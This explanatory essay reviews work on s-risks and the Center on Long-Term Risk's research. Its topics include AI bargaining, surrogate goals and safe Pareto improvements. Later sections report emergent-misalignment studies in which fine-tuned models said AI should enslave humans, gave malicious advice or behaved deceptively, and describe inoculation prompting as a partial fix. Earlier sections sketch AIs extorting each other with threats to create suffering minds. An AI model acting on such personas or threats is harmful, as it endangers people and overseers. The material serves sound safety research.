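Moral uncertainty supports preventing extinction at least as well as it supports preventing s-risks. DiGiovanni notes that severe suffering is bad according to most moral views, while there is less agreement about what makes a future good. People who are unsure which view is right might therefore favour s-risk work. But the death of everyone alive is also bad according to nearly every view. 80,000 Hours says that if it weren't concerned about future generations or non-humans, but still expected transformative AI by 2030, risks from AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top of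 its ranking because they threaten people living today. S-risks would mostly drop out of the ranking, since nearly all their potential victims are future people, animals or digital minds.

### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

Even someone who values happiness and suffering equally may dislike gambling with them. Pettigrew imagines four futures and gives each a total value. In the best, ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years (10¹⁹). In the worst, the same number are miserable for just as long (−10¹⁹). Between them are a mediocre or shorter future (10¹³) and extinction within a century (10⁶). Pettigrew gives the best future a probability of one in a million, extinction one in a thousand, the worst future one in a billion, and the mediocre or shorter future the remainder. These probabilities are speculative.

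A donor could support a charity that tries to secure a long, happy future. The charity might secure a long future without making it happy, so for every six units of probability the donation takes from extinction, three go to the best future, two to the mediocre one and one to the miserable one. A risk-neutral donor should give the money, since the best future gains three times as much probability as the miserable one.

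Pettigrew then applies a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. In one version, the chance of getting at least a certain value is raised to the power of 1.5. The best future's one-in-a-million chance then gets a weight of one in a billion, while the worst future's weight rises from one in a billion to about 1.5 in a billion. As a result, the donation's extra chance of misery counts over 300 times as much as its extra chance of bliss. This attitude to risk isn't especially cautious. Someone with roughly this attitude would choose seeing 35 new bird species for certain over a coin toss between seeing 100 and seeing none. Yet Pettigrew finds that such a person should prefer a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity.

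Pettigrew argues that this may apply even to people who enjoy risk. If a mountain guide must choose for a group, and some members would rather descend than risk serious injury, their caution seems to deserve extra weight. Choices about the future affect many cautious people too. A reader commenting on Pettigrew's forum post about the argument, *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, objects that a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain has no reason to respect attitudes to risk for their own sake.

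Another reply targets the theory, under which a cautious birdwatcher might choose a certain 49 species on each of two trips, for a total of 98, when two risky trips together would have guaranteed 100. Pettigrew answers that a person who knows about both choices in advance will consider them together and take the 100. One could also revise the values by saying that art and science make the best future better without making the worst one worse. With enough of this extra value, even a risk-averse donor would support survival, though Pettigrew finds the move rather ad hoc.

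Pettigrew's donor can't reduce misery without also making extinction more likely. Suppose a third charity could lower the probability of the miserable future by as much as the extinction charity does, and raise the probability of the mediocre future by the same amount. It would be better than the extinction charity whatever the donor's attitude to risk, because it would prevent as much misery without making good futures less likely. The argument therefore gives a risk-averse person a reason to look for effective work on s-risks before considering anything as drastic as ending humanity.

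## What work does the profile recommend, and what is the Center on Long-Term Risk doing?

Hilton divides the ways of reducing s-risks into narrow and broad interventions. Narrow interventions aim to improve the safety of a specific technology, such as transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society). Broad interventions improve general conditions. Hilton's example is international cooperation, which would reduce the incentives for war, hostage-taking and torture.

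Because so little is known about s-risks, people working on them currently spend most of their time on research or on movement-building (encouraging others to work on the problem). 80,000 Hours thinks it is particularly important for them to understand the area well before pursuing substantive goals. This is sensible advice, since an action could easily make the far future worse, but Hilton doesn't say how anyone would know when they had learned enough to act.

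Hilton also warns that only some work on related problems is among the best ways to reduce s-risks. Within AI safety, the relevant work often aims to prevent harmful interactions and extreme design mistakes. Researchers in cooperative AI, for example, look for ways to stop systems that seem safe individually from causing harm when they interact. By this standard, making a chatbot better at refusing to help with bioweapons is valuable safety work that may have little effect on s-risks.

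### The two organisations Hilton names

Hilton lists CRS and CLR as the key organisations and gives each one sentence, without assessing their research. CRS studies ethical views that might put more weight on s-risks, and considers practical ways to reduce them. CLR does research on AI, makes grants, and builds a community of people who work on s-risks.

Volunteers started the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in July 2013, and it spent only $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. It was a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, until it became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Its funders include individual donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. CLR says on its *About us* page that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". This suffering-focused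 view helps explain why it gives s-risks a higher priority than 80,000 Hours does.

In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published a research agenda called *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. It proposed looking for technical and political ways to avoid conflict between powerful AI systems, using ideas from game theory, international relations and other fields. CLR says on its *Research* page that the agenda still influences its priorities, especially its work on bargaining.

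### How AI systems that want no suffering could cause it

Suppose one AI cares about digital minds and a rival wants only computing power. The rival threatens to create millions of suffering minds unless it gets the first AI's hardware, which is the kind of extortion that Althaus and Gloor describe. The rival would rather not carry out the threat, because doing so would waste resources. But the threat works only if the first AI believes it, so the rival has a reason to commit in advance to carrying it out. If the first AI has also committed never to give in, the rival will create the suffering minds, even though neither AI wanted that.

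Advanced AIs may be able to make more credible commitments than people can, for instance by handing a decision to a subagent whose instructions others can inspect. As DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026, this could help them cooperate, because each could promise to cooperate if and only if the other had made the same promise. But they could also get stuck with commitments that conflict. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may do this before finding out that their demands are incompatible.

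DiGiovanni argues that both AIs might stick with unconditional demands, even though an obvious solution is for each to demand 60% unless the other has already made an incompatible commitment. Each might fear that a rival who saw this exception would exploit it by demanding more.

Suppose the resource is worth 100, a war would destroy half of it, and each AI has an even chance of winning what is left. Each AI can then expect an average of 25 from the war. Even giving in to the other's demand would be better, since an AI that gave in would still have 40.

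Now suppose both AIs had agreed beforehand to make the same demands they otherwise would, but to settle any clash by simulating the war and honouring the result. The winner gets all 100, so each side expects 50 instead of 25. If their demands are compatible, they share the resource as they would have without the agreement.

This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on a fair split, which even very advanced AIs might fail to do. Because the demands stay the same, neither side becomes easier to exploit or more likely to provoke a conflict. A very detailed simulation of a war might itself contain minds that suffer, but in this example, tossing a coin would give both sides the same expected result without that danger.

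Surrogate goals are another kind of SPI. Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in 2016 while working at CLR, and Baumann published the first article about them in 2017. The AI that cares about digital minds could make its successor also averse to something harmless, such as a certain number appearing on a certain screen. If the rival can win the same concessions slightly more easily by threatening to display the number, it has no reason to threaten the minds. If bargaining then fails, the rival displays the number and nobody suffers.

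This only works if the successor gives in to the new threat as often as it would have to the old one. If it gave in less often, the rival would go back to threatening the minds, and if it gave in more often, it would attract extra threats.

### Why an AI might refuse an SPI

But making conflict less destructive also makes it more tempting. Suppose only one of the two AIs has locked in a demand for 60%. Without the agreement, the other AI's best option is to concede, because 40 is better than the 25 it expects from war. With the agreement, it can refuse and expect 50 from the simulated war. The AI that made the demand would then expect 50 instead of 60, so it would have been better off without the agreement.

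An AI that foresees this will take part only if doing so doesn't make its counterpart bargain harder. DiGiovanni proposes a condition called "participation independence", under which an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart had not joined the SPI. This doesn't remove every reason to refuse, because agents that stay out might bargain more aggressively against those willing to join. The agents might also insist on different SPIs, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

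In 2024, DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé proved that, under certain assumptions, each agent would prefer to use the same kind of SPI. Their result guarantees each agent at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, those in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the example, that payoff is zero, because one efficient outcome is for the other side to take everything. A war worth 25 to each side is better than that, so the guarantee wouldn't prevent it. It would rule out conflicts that are worse for everybody than total surrender, and those matter most for s-risks.

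The assumptions are demanding. Agents must commit independently of each other, be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, and not expect to be punished for offering a compromise. DiGiovanni also reports that one of the 2024 algorithms can be exploited because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally. Making the offer conditional seems to be a simple fix, but DiGiovanni still wants to confirm formally that it works.

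In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study SPIs that rely on a simpler kind of commitment, promises whose violation others can detect afterwards. They note that proofs about SPIs usually rest on assumptions about how agents play different games, for example that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way.

### The April 2026 agenda

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default. The case for working on SPIs now is that early AIs, or the people in charge of them, might rule SPIs out by mistake. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, nobody could approve a change, so the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it cannot reach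 any human.

The agenda has three parts. First, CLR will test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs, or make clear mistakes when reasoning about them. It will also try simple remedies, such as giving a model reading material about SPIs. Second, CLR will do theoretical work on when agents would choose SPIs and what could prevent this. That work is meant to lead to a pitch to AI companies for precautions that take little effort. Third, CLR will prepare for AI systems to do much of the research, partly through a benchmark of which tasks they can do reliably. In April 2026, DiGiovanni found that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, though they helped with some tasks.

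By the summer, CLR had published a short report on its first tests and was building the benchmark. The theory gives a good reason to want AIs to keep SPIs available. How much CLR can add depends on how often an early mistake would be irreversible, and nobody has evidence about that yet.

### Malicious personas

SPIs also depend on both sides disliking the costs of conflict. An AI that cares only about how far ahead of its rival it finishes has no reason to agree to one. In the example, replacing the real war with a simulated one raises both sides from 25 to 50, so the expected gap is zero either way. A sadistic AI might prefer the real war.

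CLR's other main agenda, the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, is about where such motives could come from. It describes a shift in the charity's focus from measuring dangerous traits, especially those that matter in conflicts, to understanding and steering how they arise. CLR also now pays more attention to spite, sadism and punitiveness. A misaligned AI that wants to hurt people could do something worse than an indifferent one, even though the indifferent one might destroy everything we value.

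In this research, a persona is a set of traits that tend to occur together in a language model's training text. Training that rewards one trait may therefore bring out others. For instance, a model that learns to behave like a careless or dishonest programmer might pick up other habits of dishonest characters.

The best-known evidence comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a 2026 paper in Nature by Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its outputs. The researchers trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. When asked about unrelated subjects, some models then responded that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Up to 50% of answers were misaligned.

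The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect, which seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the character of whoever wrote them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational.

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found that the training examples needn't be harmful. He trained models on text expressing unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. One example from this line of work is a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the original study's questions 15.9% of the time on average. Training on popular tastes had no such effect, and further comparisons pointed to unpopularity as the cause.

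CLR researchers have also helped to develop a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) instruct the model in the training examples to show the unwanted trait, then leave out that instruction when they use the model. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

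The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Telling models during training that they were malicious, evil assistants greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on unpopular tastes and on examples of cheating at tasks. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that bad code is less surprising from an assistant told to be evil, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. This is supported by the finding that a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code didn't protect against misalignment.

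Despite this protection, even a mild prompt such as "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment in the treated models. Later work listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk reduced this effect by also training on clearly safe examples under ordinary prompts. A safe set equal to 5% of the data was enough if the researchers repeated it until it made up a quarter of the training.

These experiments show that narrow training can produce broadly malicious, unintended behaviour, and that a simple change to the training data can suppress much of it. They are much weaker evidence about s-risks. A model may produce text saying AI should enslave humans without having any lasting goal of doing so, and the models in the original study behaved inconsistently, and sometimes well. The questions also measured misalignment in general, and an AI could seek power or give dangerous advice without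 aiming to make anybody suffer.

It is also unclear whether the models adopt a malicious persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a questionnaire about moral values to compare models trained on insecure code with ordinary models playing eight toxic characters. The toxic characters scored low on care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code kept high scores on both while their other scores rose, a pattern none of the characters matched. This suggests that the assistant's usual character partly broke down rather than giving way to a hidden sadistic one. But a questionnaire may miss malice that shows up in behaviour, and eight characters are a small sample.

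CLR has done research that bears more directly on s-risks. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR studied whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other settings, but had not yet published the results. In mid-2026 it decided to narrow its empirical work to malevolent personas, which should tie that work more closely to s-risks.

### Backfire, transfer and capacity

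CLR acknowledges that trying to reduce s-risks can do harm. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Summer Update 2025* that many intuitive ways to reduce them backfire. CLR has a separate line of research, "strategic readiness", on when it is safe to intervene.

Its own work on SPIs provides an example. An AI might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart joins an SPI, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. Teaching that AI about SPIs could then cause real wars with AIs that don't use them. This is one reason DiGiovanni's tests target clear reasoning failures rather than broader bargaining behaviour. Work on personas has a similar problem, because training a model to look aligned could simply make its misalignment harder to detect.

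Both agendas also depend on future AIs resembling today's to some extent. DiGiovanni says it is unclear how well evidence from current models will transfer to future ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) thinks its account of personas fits instruction-following training better than training that rewards verifiably correct results. If developers rely more on the second kind, the account may become less useful. CLR defends its approach by arguing that no single path to catastrophe stands out, so it looks for lessons useful in many scenarios.

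The charity's size is a more immediate limit. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor left in August after six months as interim research director, largely over ethical differences with CLR, since Taylor does not hold a suffering-focused view. Staff departures also led the charity to cut back its community-building. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reported that "very limited capacity" was holding back the SPI agenda. Daniel Tan, who led the work on inoculation prompting, had been on sabbatical at another organisation since May, although a new researcher, Vili Kohonen, joined in June.

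A small team benefits more from each capable newcomer but has fewer people to supervise beginners. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) offered eight weeks of supervised research and £4,925 a month. CLR took eight fellows, up from four the year before. Six worked on personas, one on SPIs and one on broader strategy. Most of the researchers CLR has hired in the last four years were once fellows, so the fellowship is a realistic route to a job. Applications for 2027 have not opened, but people can join a mailing list on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship* page.

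CLR also ran a four-week online course on SPIs from 3 to 28 August 2026, partly to find people it might hire. *Announcing the CLR Fundamentals Program*, from the January 2026 round of CLR's introductory course, also points complete beginners to an S-risk Introductory Fellowship at CRS.

More experienced researchers can become affiliates, who choose their own projects on s-risks and receive a salary on renewable one-year contracts. Four had joined by November 2026, and the Center on Long-Term Risk was still inviting others to apply on its *Research Affiliates Program* (2026) page. Applicants need their own research direction and examples of past work. By December, DiGiovanni had also posted 2027 plans for the SPI agenda, warning that expert feedback might change them.
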